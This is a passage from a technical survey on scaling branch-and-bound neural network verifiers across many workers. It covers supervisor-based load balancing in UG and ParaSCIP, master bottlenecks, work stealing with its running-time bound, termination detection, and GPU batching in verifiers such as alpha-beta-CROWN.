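The test used five of the hardest ACAS Xu queries that four cores could prove within two hours. The initial budget was 5 seconds. The number of pieces per division grew from 4 with four workers to 16 with 1,000. Each query's result is the median of three runs, taken to reduce the effect of network delays.

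The mean running time fell at a steady rate as the number of workers grew to more than a hundred, and leveled off only when runs took a few minutes. With equal numbers of workers, the cloud version took about as long as the ordinary threaded one, so gg itself added little overhead.

The growing time budgets may explain part of the leveling off. A piece that results from m successive timeouts cannot start until budgets of 5, 7.5, 11.25 seconds and so on have run out, which takes 10 × (1.5^m − 1) seconds. That is 66 seconds for m = 5 and 246 seconds for m = 8. Adding workers does not shorten this wait, so it sets a minimum running time for a query with a region that repeatedly times out.

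These results come from five queries on tiny networks, all with input splits, so they may not generalize to other verification problems. Wu and colleagues left the scaling of ReLU splits to later work.

### A supervisor that does not hold the tree

Parallel integer programming has scaled to many more machines. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is the problem of finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network can be written in this form, with a 0-1 variable for each unstable neuron. MIP solvers also use branch-and-bound.

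The Ubiquity Generator framework (UG), developed at the Zuse Institute Berlin, runs many copies of an existing MIP solver in parallel. Its two best-known products use the solver SCIP. FiberSCIP runs on the cores of one computer, and ParaSCIP runs on many computers that exchange messages. They share load-balancing code, which Shinano, Heinz and colleagues (2013) describe in detail in *FiberSCIP*.

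One process, the LoadCoordinator, acts as supervisor. It simplifies the problem and sends a complete copy to every worker once at the start. Each worker then searches and stores a whole subtree using its own copy of SCIP. The supervisor keeps only a small pool of unassigned subproblems and a record of those it has assigned. A message that transfers a subproblem contains only the variable bounds that differ from the original, much like a verifier's list of splits.

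The supervisor tries to keep at least p promising subproblems in its pool, so that it can serve a worker as soon as one becomes idle. In minimization, a subproblem with a low bound is far from being ruled out and probably has a large subtree below it. UG therefore calls a subproblem heavy when

(its bound − lowest bound in the whole tree) / max(|lowest bound in the whole tree|, 1)

is below a chosen threshold. When the pool contains fewer than p heavy subproblems, the supervisor asks selected workers to enter collecting mode, starting with those that have the lowest bounds. Such a worker switches to searching in order of bound, and alternates between solving subproblems and sending them back. Collecting stops when the pool holds more than about 1.5p heavy subproblems.

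Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers* how ParaSCIP adjusts collecting during a run. At first only one worker may be in collecting mode. The limit rises by one whenever the pool has stayed empty for ten seconds. If less than ten seconds pass between two rounds of collecting, p doubles. Having few collecting workers concentrates the search on the hard part of the tree, while adding more prevents idle time.

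Split-and-Conquer identifies large pieces only when they time out, and then discards the work done on them. UG takes some of the worker's open subproblems and lets the worker continue with the rest. UG's approach makes the program more complicated, since the solver has to hand over parts of its tree in the middle of a search.

The messages themselves add very little time on one computer. Over 56 test problems, FiberSCIP with a single worker averaged 623.7 seconds, compared with 623.5 seconds for ordinary SCIP. Simplifying the problem a second time inside the worker, which is the default, raised the average to 669.5 seconds.

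### Ramp-up

The search starts with one subproblem, so most workers are idle at first. Ramp-up is the phase before there are enough open subproblems to occupy every worker. With 1,024 workers, even a perfectly balanced tree needs ten levels of splits. If each subproblem takes two seconds, ramp-up lasts 20 seconds, and workers are busy for 10 percent of that time on average. An unbalanced tree takes longer. If every split immediately closes one of its two halves, there are never more than two open subproblems, so a third worker never has anything to do.

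In UG's normal ramp-up, each active worker sends half of the new subproblems back to the supervisor, which passes them to idle workers. Split-and-Conquer instead cuts the query into one piece per worker before solving anything. This keeps all workers busy from the start but risks unnecessary splits.

UG's other method is racing. All workers start on the whole problem but with different settings, so they build different trees. After a while the supervisor picks a winner, based on its bound and its number of open subproblems, and distributes the winner's open subproblems among all workers. It discards the other trees but keeps any solutions found in them. If the winner has too few open subproblems, normal ramp-up follows. In a solver for graph-cutting problems, described in *Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems* (2022), the race ends once one thread has created a set number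 of open subproblems.

Racing keeps processors busy without dividing any work, so it helps only if the settings differ greatly in how well they suit the problem. *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (2025) reports mixed results from a competition on problems whose variables are all 0 or 1. There, FiberSCIP raced until the time limit and never divided a tree. It reached the best known answer on 270 of 397 yes-or-no problems, which are closer to verification queries, compared with 241 for ordinary SCIP. On 478 optimization problems, it reached the best known answer on 245, compared with 263 for SCIP.

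*Speeding Up MIP-Based NNV via Automated Configuration* shows why racing could help verification. One configuration of a MIP solver was 500 times faster than the default on one query but timed out on another that the default could solve. The paper therefore runs a portfolio of complementary configurations in parallel, which resembles a race except that the winner's tree is not divided afterward.

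### What the largest runs achieved

ParaSCIP solved 21 previously unsolved problems from the public MIPLIB collections. The hardest, rmine10, took 48 successive jobs, about 75 days and roughly 5,660 years of processor time. The largest job had 79,984 workers under one supervisor. In many jobs, workers were idle for less than 2 percent of the time. The highest idle time, 27.5 percent, came from a job that a hardware fault stopped early, so the slow opening phase made up a larger share of its running time.

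Supercomputers limit the length of each job, so ParaSCIP saved its state between jobs. It stored only the subproblems with no ancestor in the supervisor's records, about 10,000, which was far fewer than the open nodes in the full tree. The next job had to rebuild the missing parts, but it could also simplify each saved subproblem again. Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues found that the benefit of simplifying again often outweighed the repeated work.

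Parallel efficiency can be low even when idle time is low, because workers may be busy with subproblems that a single-threaded solver would never have visited. No one could run rmine10 on one core for comparison. In *N2N*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured speedups on 50 problems that single-threaded SCIP solves in 1 to 24 hours. They compared ParaSCIP with their own supervisor-based framework, also called N2N, on two clusters.

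| Processes | ParaSCIP, Kunpeng cluster | N2N, Kunpeng cluster | ParaSCIP, x86 cluster | N2N, x86 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 6.1 | 12.7 |

With 1,000 processes, ParaSCIP's efficiency was about 1 percent, and going from 100 to 1,000 processes made it only 16 to 23 percent faster. On the x86 cluster, it solved 42 of the 50 problems within a day, while single-threaded SCIP solved 46. N2N was about twice as fast, but part of that lead came from better preprocessing and extra search methods rather than load balancing.

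The test problems explain much of the difference from rmine10. They were selected for having trees of at least 1,000 nodes, which could mean only one node for each of 1,000 processes. With HiGHS, another solver, N2N reached speedups of only 4.4 and 3.1 on 1,000 processes. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that HiGHS spends longer on the first node and visits about a quarter as many nodes as SCIP, which leaves less work to share. Verification queries also vary in tree size, and a median tree of a few dozen branches is too small to keep 1,000 workers busy.

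### Use on verification queries

There appears to be no published run of UG, ParaSCIP or FiberSCIP on neural network verification. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) lists the solvers that UG has parallelized, including SCIP-Jack, a network-design solver that ran on up to 43,000 cores, but no neural network verifier. UG could in principle parallelize one, since it treats the solver as a replaceable part, and specialized versions of SCIP need little extra code (57 lines for the pseudo-Boolean version).

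The closest experiment computes neuron ranges for the verifier in parallel but does not divide the search tree. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a way to narrow each neuron's range by solving small MIPs. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, so the program can process them all at once. For layers of 256 neurons, it used 512 processor threads, two per neuron, and it can spread the work over several machines.

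### When the master saturates

A master can answer only so many requests per second. Suppose each request takes it s seconds and a worker needs t seconds on average for the task it receives. With p workers, about p/t requests arrive per second, and the master can answer at most 1/s. It keeps up as long as

p ≤ t/s.

Adding workers beyond t/s only lengthens the line of workers waiting for the master. A run with n tasks takes at least ns seconds, because the master spends s seconds serving each task.

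The table assumes that a request takes 0.1 milliseconds. The first two task times are the average times per branch for Beta-CROWN and the LP-based BaBSR on the Base image network.

| One request hands out | Mean task time | Workers one master can supply |
|---|---|---|
| One Beta-CROWN subproblem | 0.44 ms | 4 |
| One BaBSR subproblem | 2.3 s | 23,000 |
| One Split-and-Conquer call of 5 s | 5 s | 50,000 |

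If the master took s = 0.1 milliseconds to hand out each branch, handing out the 510,000 branches of an average 226-second Beta-CROWN query would take 51 seconds, so the speedup could not exceed 4.4. The same kind of limit applies to threads that share a queue in memory, but s is then the time one thread locks the queue, which is usually far shorter.

Both s and t can change during a run. Toward the end, most of the remaining subproblems are tiny, so t drops sharply and requests arrive much faster. ParaSCIP's developers found that the supervisor could receive so many completion messages that it risked being unable to collect new work. Their supervisor now detects periods when fewer than 90 percent of the workers are active although plenty of open subproblems remain. It then collects a large stock of subproblems before handing any out.

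Status reports add to the supervisor's load even when no work moves. If 80,000 workers each report once a second, the supervisor has 12.5 microseconds per message. With one report a minute, it has 0.75 milliseconds. ParaSCIP therefore lengthens the interval between reports on large machines, so its supervisor makes decisions from slightly outdated information.

Forcing messages into a fixed order makes performance much worse. In UG's deterministic mode, repeated runs produce the same tree. Workers may send messages only when they hold a token, which the supervisor passes from one worker to the next. A full round takes time proportional to the number of workers. On ten smaller problems, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.7 and 1.4 with 100 processes, but 0.77 and 0.57 with 1,000, which is slower than a single thread. They suggest the token as a possible cause. N2N reaches speedups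 of 2.5 and 2.8 by fixing only the order in which the supervisor creates tasks and merges their results.

### Raising the limit

The simplest remedy is to make tasks larger. UG gives each worker the root of a subtree, which may keep it busy for minutes or hours, and this is how one supervisor could serve 79,984 workers. But large tasks bring back the imbalance of a static division, because near the end the other workers may be waiting for the last task to finish.

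These two limits leave a range of useful task sizes. Let W be the total work in seconds. A task should take longer than p × s, or the master saturates, and less than W/p, or there are fewer tasks than workers. For a ten-hour proof on 1,000 workers, with s again at 0.1 milliseconds, the range is a comfortable 0.1 to 36 seconds. It shrinks as workers are added and vanishes when p reaches the square root of W/s, which is about 1,500 workers for a 226-second query. Unequal tasks narrow the range further, since the largest task must also take less than W/p.

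Another remedy is to send several subproblems per request. If each additional subproblem adds c seconds to the master's work, a request for k of them takes s + kc seconds and keeps a worker busy for kt. The limit becomes

p ≤ kt / (s + kc).

With c at one microsecond, requesting 100 Beta-CROWN subproblems at a time raises the limit from 4 workers to about 220, and requesting 1,000 raises it to about 400. No request size can raise it above t/c, which is 440. ParaSCIP sends subproblems in bulk because its normal protocol makes the worker and the supervisor synchronize for each one. However, a worker with a large private stock may be holding subproblems that idle workers could use.

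Intermediate masters, often called hubs, divide the requests among several processes. Each hub serves its own group of up to t/s workers and contacts the top master only when it needs another bundle of k subproblems. If the top master handles a bundle in no more time than a single request, it can supply k hubs and therefore kt/s workers. Wang, Liu and colleagues list PEBBL, CHiPPS and DIP as optimization frameworks with this structure. ParaSCIP's first design also had two layers of supervisors, but its developers removed the second layer and found no reason to restore it in runs with up to 79,984 workers.

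## Work stealing between cores and between machines

In work stealing, an idle worker (the thief) takes subproblems directly from a busy one (the victim), which avoids the bottleneck of a central master. Workers with enough to do spend almost no time on load balancing.

### A queue with two ends

In the classical scheme, each worker stores its open subproblems in a deque, or double-ended queue.

1. After a split, the worker continues with one half and puts the other at the back of its deque.
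2. After closing a subproblem, it takes the next one from the back, which is the one it added most recently. Each worker therefore searches depth-first.
3. If its deque is empty, it picks another worker at random and takes the subproblem at the front of that worker's deque, which is the oldest.
4. If the victim's deque is empty too, it tries another random victim.

Maeda and Taura (2026), whose *GTaP* system runs many small tasks on a GPU, name two advantages of work stealing over a single shared queue. Workers rarely compete for the same queue, and each mostly runs tasks it has just created, whose data is still nearby. In a verifier, that data includes the parent's neuron ranges, α values and β values.

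Depth-first search also saves memory. *Exact classical bounds of bipartite correlation Bell inequalities using improved branch-and-bound* (Márton, Diviánszky and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute limits that classical physics sets on certain quantum experiments, and shows that each worker keeps at most one unexplored sibling per level of the tree. A depth-first verifier with 200 unstable neurons would need room for at most 201 subproblems per worker, whereas a verifier that always takes the lowest bound may have to store a large part of the tree.

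The oldest subproblem is the result of the fewest splits and usually has the largest subtree below it. Márton and colleagues also send the oldest one to the receiving thread, because it keeps that thread busy for longer and reduces the number of transfers. If every split divides the work evenly, the oldest subproblem contains at least half of its owner's remaining work.

### The eight subtrees again

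Suppose four workers each get two of the eight subtrees, in the order listed earlier, and start with the larger of the two. Worker 1 starts on the 200-second subtree, and the 40-second one waits at the front of its deque. Assume that splits are even, steals take no time, and the thieves happen to pick the victims shown.

| Time | Thief | Victim | Work stolen | Work the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
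| 12 s | Worker 4 | Worker 1 | 40 s | 188 s |
| 18 s | Worker 3 | Worker 1 | 100 s | 82 s |
| 30 s | Worker 2 | Worker 1 | 50 s | 20 s |
| 50 s | Worker 1 | Worker 3 | 50 s | 18 s |
| 52 s | Worker 4 | Worker 1 | 25 s | 23 s |
| 68 s | Worker 3 | Worker 2 | 6.25 s | 5.75 s |

After 68 seconds, only 28 seconds of work remain, and the workers keep dividing it into smaller pieces. They all finish at about 75 seconds, which is the ideal time. A queue of fixed subtrees needed 200 seconds. Split-and-Conquer needed 119.5 seconds with its 25-second budget, though in that example the large subtree divided less evenly.

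### When the oldest subproblem is a poor choice

Suppose every split of the 200-second subtree leaves 90 percent of the work on one side. If the worker always continues with the larger half, its deque fills with subproblems of 20, 18 and 16.2 seconds, and the first thief gets only 20 seconds of work. If it continues with the smaller half instead, the first thief can take the 180-second half from the front of the deque. Starting with the smaller half helps load balancing, but it may delay a refutation because the half whose bound is lower is often more likely to contain a counterexample.

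A subproblem's depth in a verification tree also doesn't reliably predict the size of its subtree. In the rough model used earlier, where each split raises the bound by 0.1, a subproblem near the root with a bound of −0.1 has two leaves, while a much deeper one with a bound of −0.6 has 64. The thief would do better to take the subproblem with the lowest bound, which is how UG's supervisor chooses heavy subproblems, but searching the victim's list takes longer than removing the item at the front.

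The rule can even have the opposite of its intended effect in a verifier such as BaBSR, which always processes the subproblem with the lowest bound first. The oldest subproblem on the list is probably among the easiest, because its bound was high enough that the verifier chose others ahead of it many times.

In a chain-like tree, where one half of every split closes at once, the deque stays empty and there is nothing to steal.

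### A bound on the running time

Blumofe and Leiserson proved in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* that the expected running time on P workers is

T₁/P + O(T∞).

T₁ is the time one worker needs for the whole computation, and T∞ is the time an unlimited number of workers would need. In a search tree, T₁ is the total time for all subproblems, and T∞ is the time along the slowest path from the root to a leaf, because a subproblem cannot start before its parent has finished. With P workers, no scheduling method can finish in less than either T₁/P or T∞, so work stealing comes within a constant factor of the best possible time. It also needs at most P times the memory of a serial run.

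At any moment, each of the P workers is either processing a subproblem or trying to steal one. The workers spend a total of T₁ on processing. If they spend a total of S on stealing, the running time is (T₁ + S)/P, and it remains to show that S is at most proportional to P × T∞.

The subproblems with the longest chains of work below them tend to be at the front of the deques, where thieves steal from. If thieves make P random attempts, they all miss a given deque with a probability of about (1 − 1/P)^P, or roughly 37 percent. So within a few times P attempts, some thief will usually take the critical subproblem and start on it, which shortens the longest remaining chain by a step. The number of steps is proportional to T∞, so the expected number of attempts is proportional to P × T∞. Dividing by P gives the second term of the bound.

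The table applies the bound to three trees, with the constant hidden in O(T∞) set to 1. Each tree has 131,071 subproblems that take one millisecond each, so T₁ is 131 seconds. In practice, the constant depends on how long a steal takes.

| Shape of the tree | T∞ | Time, 48 workers | Speedup | Time, 1,000 workers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even, 16 splits deep | 0.017 s | 2.75 s | 47.7 | 0.15 s | 885 |
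| Uneven, 200 splits deep | 0.201 s | 2.93 s | 44.7 | 0.33 s | 395 |
| A chain: one half of every split closes at once | 65.5 s | 68.3 s | 1.9 | 65.7 s | 2.0 |

A chain of this size is unlikely with ReLU splits. A path can't have more splits than there are unstable neurons, so with 200 unstable neurons a pure chain has only 401 nodes. Long paths matter more when each subproblem is slow. In an average BaBSR query of 2,368 seconds, a longest path of 20 subproblems would make T∞ about 46 seconds, so the speedup could not exceed about 51 with any number of workers.

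Blumofe and Leiserson assume a "fully strict" computation, which roughly means that a task reports its results only to the task that created it. Tree search fits this assumption, but verification breaks others:

- The bound treats the total work as fixed. This is reasonable for a proof with a fixed splitting rule, but a counterexample can end the run at any point.
- A steal has to take a small, constant time. Between threads it may only mean passing a pointer, but between machines the thief also needs the subproblem's data.
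- Each worker should process one subproblem at a time at a steady speed. A GPU is fast only when it bounds many together, and a depth-first search provides few at once.

### Work stealing in nnenum

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes nnenum, a verifier with a parallel search that its developers call work stealing. In its exact mode, nnenum carries a whole set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time, splitting the set in two whenever a neuron could be in either phase. Each set that reaches the output has followed one path, meaning one combination of phases, and the program checks it for a violation. The tree therefore has a leaf for every combination that some input can produce, and no branch closes early.

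Each thread keeps its own list of sets and searches them as in the serial version. From time to time, the threads write the lengths of their lists to a shared data structure. If a thread has run out of sets, the others push some of theirs to a global queue, where idle threads can pick them up. Unlike in classical work stealing, no thread takes sets directly from another's list.

Márton and colleagues use a similar method. After a set number of search steps, a busy thread checks whether another thread is idle, and if so it copies its oldest subproblem into a shared buffer. No thread changes another thread's list of subproblems. An idle thread has to wait for the next check, but checking too often makes the shared buffer a bottleneck.

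Bak and colleagues measured the parallel search on property 2 of ACAS Xu network 4-2. In an earlier comparison, every tool had either run out of memory on this query or failed to finish within 55 minutes. Their search covered 484,555 paths in 655 seconds on one thread of a laptop and in about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. This roughly 44-fold difference reflects different processors as well as more cores, so it doesn't measure parallel speedup.

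Within each machine, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time, up to the number of physical cores. Hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core, sped up the search much less. Even with all cores in use, the threads spent about 90 percent of their computing time on the search itself. The query suited the method because it gave each of the 48 cores about 10,000 paths, and each path took over a millisecond.

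On the laptop, which has six physical cores, the parallel version ran 12 threads. The serial version took between 40 seconds and the ten-minute limit to prove each of 39 properties that hold, and the parallel version was 4.4 to 5.1 times faster on all of them. On the 484,555-path query, for example, the time in this set of runs fell from 597 to 125 seconds. Relative to the six physical cores, the parallel efficiency was 74 to 85 percent.

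The speedups were far less regular on queries with a counterexample. All of the following concern property 2:

| Network | Serial | 12 threads | Approximate speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-9 | 61 s | 1 s | 61 |
| 2-9 | 94 s | 2 s | 47 |
| 1-6 | 175 s | 19 s | 9 |
| 5-3 | 141 s | 24 s | 6 |
| 1-3 | 26 s | 21 s | 1.2 |
| 3-6 | 2 s | 5 s | 0.4 |

### Why refutations speed up erratically

Suppose a tree has two halves that take 100 seconds each to search, and the only counterexample lies one second into the second half. A single worker that starts with the first half needs 101 seconds. Two workers, one on each half, need one second, a speedup of 101. If the counterexample lies one second into the first half instead, a single worker also needs one second, so adding a second worker gives no speedup.

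If steals take no time and the threads don't slow each other down, stealing the oldest subproblem from a depth-first worker cannot delay finding a counterexample. The thief starts the stolen subproblem before the victim would have reached it, and the victim reaches its other subproblems no later than it would have without the steal. Every subproblem therefore starts at least as early as in the serial search.

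Other ways of sharing work do not have this guarantee. Suppose two workers share one stack, with subproblem A on top of B, and always take the newest subproblem. A single worker would find a counterexample two splits below A, in its third step. The two workers take A and B at the same time. If B's children land on top of A's, both workers continue below B and may search its entire subtree before they return to A's children.

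Lai and Sahni showed in *Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (1984) that adding processors to a branch-and-bound search for optimization can slow it down, or speed it up by a larger factor than the increase in processors.

Bak and colleagues do not explain why one query slowed down from 2 to 5 seconds. A set leading to the counterexample may have waited in the global queue while the thread that previously owned it worked on something else. The 12 threads also shared six cores, so each ran more slowly than a single thread would.

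A GPU program for a graph problem shows the same contrast between exhaustive searches and searches that can stop early. Amro, Fakhri and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Vertex Cover Algorithms on GPUs with Component-Aware Parallel Branching*, look for a set of at most k vertices that touches every edge of a graph. If k is one below the minimum size, no solution exists and the program must search the whole tree, as in a proof. If k equals the minimum, it can stop at the first solution. They compared assigning subtrees in advance with sharing work during the run. On ten of their graphs, sharing made the search 8 to 848 times faster when there was no solution. When there was one, the effect ranged from a 135-fold speedup to a 1.5-fold slowdown.

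The benefit of sharing can depend heavily on k. On the graph with the largest gain, sharing cut the time from 1,864 to 2.2 seconds when k was one below the minimum, but raised it from 0.006 to 0.008 seconds when k was at the minimum.

### Choosing a victim on one machine

The choice of victim matters even within one computer. Large servers have several groups of cores, each with its own memory, and a core reaches its own group's memory faster than that of other groups. Wang, Gonthier and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fine-Grained Parallelism Through Dynamic Load Balancing on Multi-Socket Many-Core Systems*, tested stealing on a machine with 192 cores in eight groups. The thief writes a request to a memory cell that belongs to the victim, and the victim then moves up to a set number of tasks to the thief's queue.

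Tuning the probability that a thief picks a victim in its own group, for each of nine benchmark programs, showed that six ran best when thieves stole only within their group. The program most similar to a verifier is Unbalanced Tree Search, which explores an artificial tree whose subtrees vary greatly in size. It ran best when thieves stole only within their group and took up to 32 tasks per request. Stealing reduced its running time to 6.6 seconds, from 9.0 seconds when tasks were assigned in rotation. The thieves sent 19.1 million requests, and about a quarter of them returned work, averaging ten tasks each.

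An earlier design by the same group failed almost completely. Each worker had many small queues, and a thief requested work from one particular queue. Victims handled 62 percent of the requests, but less than 1 percent of those were still valid, and only about 0.01 percent of the valid ones led to a steal. The later version let a thief request any of the victim's tasks.

Moving a task to another core takes more than 100 nanoseconds in the system. This is too long for a program whose tasks take only 10 to 80 processor cycles. One of the system's two load-balancing methods increased the running time of such a program, which computes Fibonacci numbers, from 8.1 to 9.9 seconds. Processing one of nnenum's paths takes more than 10,000 times as long as the transfer, although a verifier may also have to copy the subproblem's data, which would lengthen the transfer.

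### Stealing between machines

On a cluster, the victim's subproblems are in another computer's memory. The thief can send a request, but the victim has to interrupt its search to answer. Alternatively, the thief can use network hardware that reads and changes remote memory directly. *Scalable Work Stealing*, by Dinan and colleagues, reports high efficiency and low overhead on up to 8,192 processors. One of its three test programs was Unbalanced Tree Search.

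A thief normally has to inspect the victim's queue before it can claim work from it. In *Optimizing Work Stealing Communication with Structured Atomic Operations*, Cartier, Dinan and Larkins pack the queue's bookkeeping into a compact form so that the thief can inspect the queue and claim work in a single remote operation. This halves the communication for each steal but makes the local queue slightly more complicated to manage.

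Failed steals become a problem when few workers have spare subproblems. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 workers have any and that each attempt to steal takes 20 microseconds. A thief then needs about 100 attempts, or two milliseconds, to find work. Together, the 990 thieves send each busy worker about 50,000 requests per second. If each request takes 5 microseconds to answer, the busy workers spend a quarter of their time answering requests while all the others have no work. Thieves can send fewer requests by waiting longer after each failure, but they then take longer to find new work.

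According to Pamnany and colleagues, general-purpose work stealing can scale poorly beyond about 6,000 processors because failed steals increase sharply. They mention one system that reached 163,000 cores, but it was specialized for iterative applications. Such applications can reuse load information from earlier iterations, whereas a verifier searches each tree only once.

A thief can reduce the number of steals by taking half of the victim's subproblems instead of one. It then has enough for other workers to steal from it, so the number of workers with subproblems to share can double in every round. In the best case, work from one machine reaches 1,024 machines in ten rounds.

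This method, known as steal-half, suits a list of subproblems of similar size, but it can take too much from a depth-first worker. If a deque contains subproblems of 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 seconds, stealing the oldest two takes 80 percent of the work, and the victim will soon have to steal some back.

Thieves on a cluster can also start with nearby victims. In *Hierarchical Work Stealing on Manycore Clusters*, Min and colleagues have a thief try the cores on its own processor first, then other processors in the same machine, and only then other machines. This keeps communication overhead low for most transfers. But if the large subtrees are all on one machine, thieves on other machines waste time on local attempts before trying that one.

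### Knowing when the search is over

Repeated failed steals do not show that the search is finished, because a busy worker may be about to split its last subproblem, or a stolen subproblem may still be traveling over the network. A verifier that stopped too early would report a proof without checking all of the input set. Stopping after a refutation is simpler, since the worker that finds a counterexample can signal all the others to stop.

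On a single machine, the threads can keep a shared count of open subproblems and stop when it reaches zero. In the program by Márton and colleagues, the search ends when all threads are idle and no work is in transit. Across machines, updating a shared counter would require a message for every split, so the workers need a method that uses fewer messages.

A common way to detect that the search is over is to pass a token around a ring of workers. Each worker holds the token until it is idle, then sends it on, marking it if the worker has given away any work since it last had the token. The search is over when the token returns unmarked and the worker that started the round is still idle. If the token returns marked, the workers need another round, because the work may have gone to a worker that the token had already passed. To account for subproblems in transit, a victim counts as busy until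 the thief confirms receipt. With 8,192 workers and 5 microseconds per step, one round takes at least 41 milliseconds, which is negligible in a long search but noticeable in a query that lasts a fraction of a second.

Another solution assigns the whole search a credit of 1. A worker that gives away work also hands over part of its credit. Idle workers return their credit to a coordinator, which ends the search when it has received the full amount. The coordinator handles only the returned credit, not the subproblems.

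In a verifier, each split can give half of the parent's credit to each child, so a subproblem after d splits has credit 1/2^d. If one half of the query closes immediately and the other closes after one more split, the credits add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A lost subproblem would leave the total below 1, so the method also guards against false proofs. The program must store the credits exactly, because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent a sum such as 1/2 + 1/2^200.

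Márton and colleagues use the same kind of count to track progress. They warn that it measures the share of the search space covered and does not predict the remaining time. A single easy subproblem near the root can account for half of the total, while the other half takes hours.

### One shared queue or many

The GNU version of OpenMP, a standard system for running tasks on several cores, keeps all tasks in one queue behind a single lock. Wang, Gonthier and colleagues gave each worker its own queue instead, which made a chessboard puzzle program up to 96.5 times faster on 192 threads. The gain was much smaller for programs with long tasks, because their threads rarely had to wait for the lock.

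Recent studies have made similar comparisons within a GPU. In these studies, each small group of GPU threads runs a separate search, whereas GPU verifiers bound many subproblems of one search together. The results are therefore more useful for comparing queue designs than for predicting how fast a verifier would be.

Maeda and Taura compared one global queue with work stealing on an Nvidia H100 GPU, using a Fibonacci program with extremely small tasks. The global queue soon became a bottleneck as they added threads, and work stealing was faster. Work stealing improved further when a group of 32 threads could take up to 32 tasks in one operation, because the group then coordinated only once per batch.

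The vertex-cover program by Amro and colleagues does well with a shared queue. Each group of threads keeps its own stack and puts nodes in the shared queue only to supply idle groups. On graphs with long running times, the program spent little time on either the stacks or the queue. It uses the queue only for surplus work, much as nnenum does, whereas Maeda and Taura's global design sends every task through the queue.

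In vertex-cover tests on 17 graphs, sharing work made the GPU program between 8 and 1,038 times faster than assigning fixed subtrees when it had to find the smallest possible cover. With fixed subtrees, the GPU program was slower than a serial CPU program on 14 of the graphs. Part of the speedup came from another feature of the work-sharing version, which lets different groups work on separate components of the same graph.

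Fixed assignment can still be faster than work stealing when the subtrees are small and similar. Maeda and Taura counted groups of k mutually connected nodes in large networks and compared their work-stealing program with KCGPU, which permanently assigns each subtree to one group of threads. On a network of co-authors with k = 9, stealing reduced the time from 116 to 22 seconds. On a social network with k = 5, where the searches were shallow, KCGPU took 0.8 seconds and the stealing program took 3.5.

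## Bounding many subproblems at once on one GPU

GPU verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run one program that keeps all the open subproblems in a pool. The program repeatedly takes a batch from the pool and bounds the whole batch in one pass over the GPU, rather than giving each group of threads its own subtree. The GPU spreads the arithmetic over its cores, so the verifier doesn't need work stealing or a protocol for finding idle workers, but it needs enough open subproblems to fill the batch. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this combination of bound propagation and branch-and-bound as the method that state-of-the-art verifiers use.

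### One round

Wang and colleagues give the loop for their original verifier, and later versions keep its outline. With a batch size of B, one round goes as follows:

1. Take B open subproblems from the pool, or all of them if there are fewer than B.
2. Score the unstable neurons of each subproblem and choose one to split. Different subproblems can split on different neurons.
3. Form the two children of each subproblem, 2B in all.
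4. Bound all the children together, improving their α and β values by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues use 20 steps.
5. Run the real network on the input where each child's bound is lowest, and stop if one of these inputs is a counterexample.
6. Drop the children with positive bounds and return the others to the pool.

An empty pool means that the property holds.

### Why the children can share one computation

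The small network from the first section had the margin ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.25, and the verifier split on neuron 2. The two children share the output weights, 1 and −1. To bound both children together, the verifier makes one copy of these weights for each child and multiplies each copy by that child's slopes.

| Child | Slope for neuron 1 | Slope for neuron 2 | Output weights times slopes |
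|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 active | 1 | 1 | 1, −1 |
| Neuron 2 inactive | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

It then multiplies both rows by the input weights, 1 and 2. The first row gives 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1 and the second gives 0. These are the coefficients of x in the two bounds found earlier, 1.25 − x and 0.25. Both children went through the same operations with the same weights, and only the slopes differed.

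A real network has many more rows, and they are longer. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, the batch contains K children, and the verifier bounds M margins for each child (M = 9 if it compares the correct digit with every wrong one).

| Data for one layer | Shape | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | 256 × 256 | One for the whole batch |
| Coefficients A, carried back from the output | K × M × 256 | One set per child |
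| Slopes D | K × M × 256 | One set per child |
| Split marks S (−1 active, +1 inactive, 0 not split) | K × 256 | One set per child |
| Multipliers β | K × 256, zero except at split neurons | One set per child |

One backward step through the layer replaces A with (AD + βS)W. The products with D and S only rescale individual entries. To multiply by W, the verifier stacks the rows of all the children into one matrix with K × M rows, so a single matrix multiplication handles the whole batch.

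With one child and one margin, the GPU reads 65,536 weights to do 65,536 multiplications, and it spends most of its time fetching data and starting the operation. Bounding 8,192 children together lets it use each weight it reads 8,192 times.

### What batching does to load balancing

In effect, the verifier redistributes all the work at the start of every round, because no place in the batch is reserved for a particular subtree. A closed subtree has no subproblems left in the pool, so the next round fills its places with subproblems from the larger subtrees. The 200-second subtree that kept one of four workers busy in the earlier examples would take up more and more of the batch as the others closed.

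Every child in a round gets the same computation, so they all finish together. This removes the waiting but can waste work, because some children need less computation than others. Suppose half the children in a batch have positive bounds after 5 of the 20 gradient steps. If they stay in the batch for the other 15, the verifier spends 37.5 percent of the round's computation on subproblems it could already have closed.

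De Palma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when choosing how many steps to use. Their verifier, BaDNB, starts with few steps and moves to a slower, tighter setting when

average improvement per split < gain from tighter bounding × (old time / new time).

If the slower setting raises the bound of a test subproblem by 0.04 and takes twice as long, the right-hand side is 0.02. The verifier switches to the slower setting once a split typically raises the bound by less than 0.02. It measures the improvement at the subproblem with the lowest bound in the batch, so the easier subproblems also get the extra steps.

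### Underfilled batches

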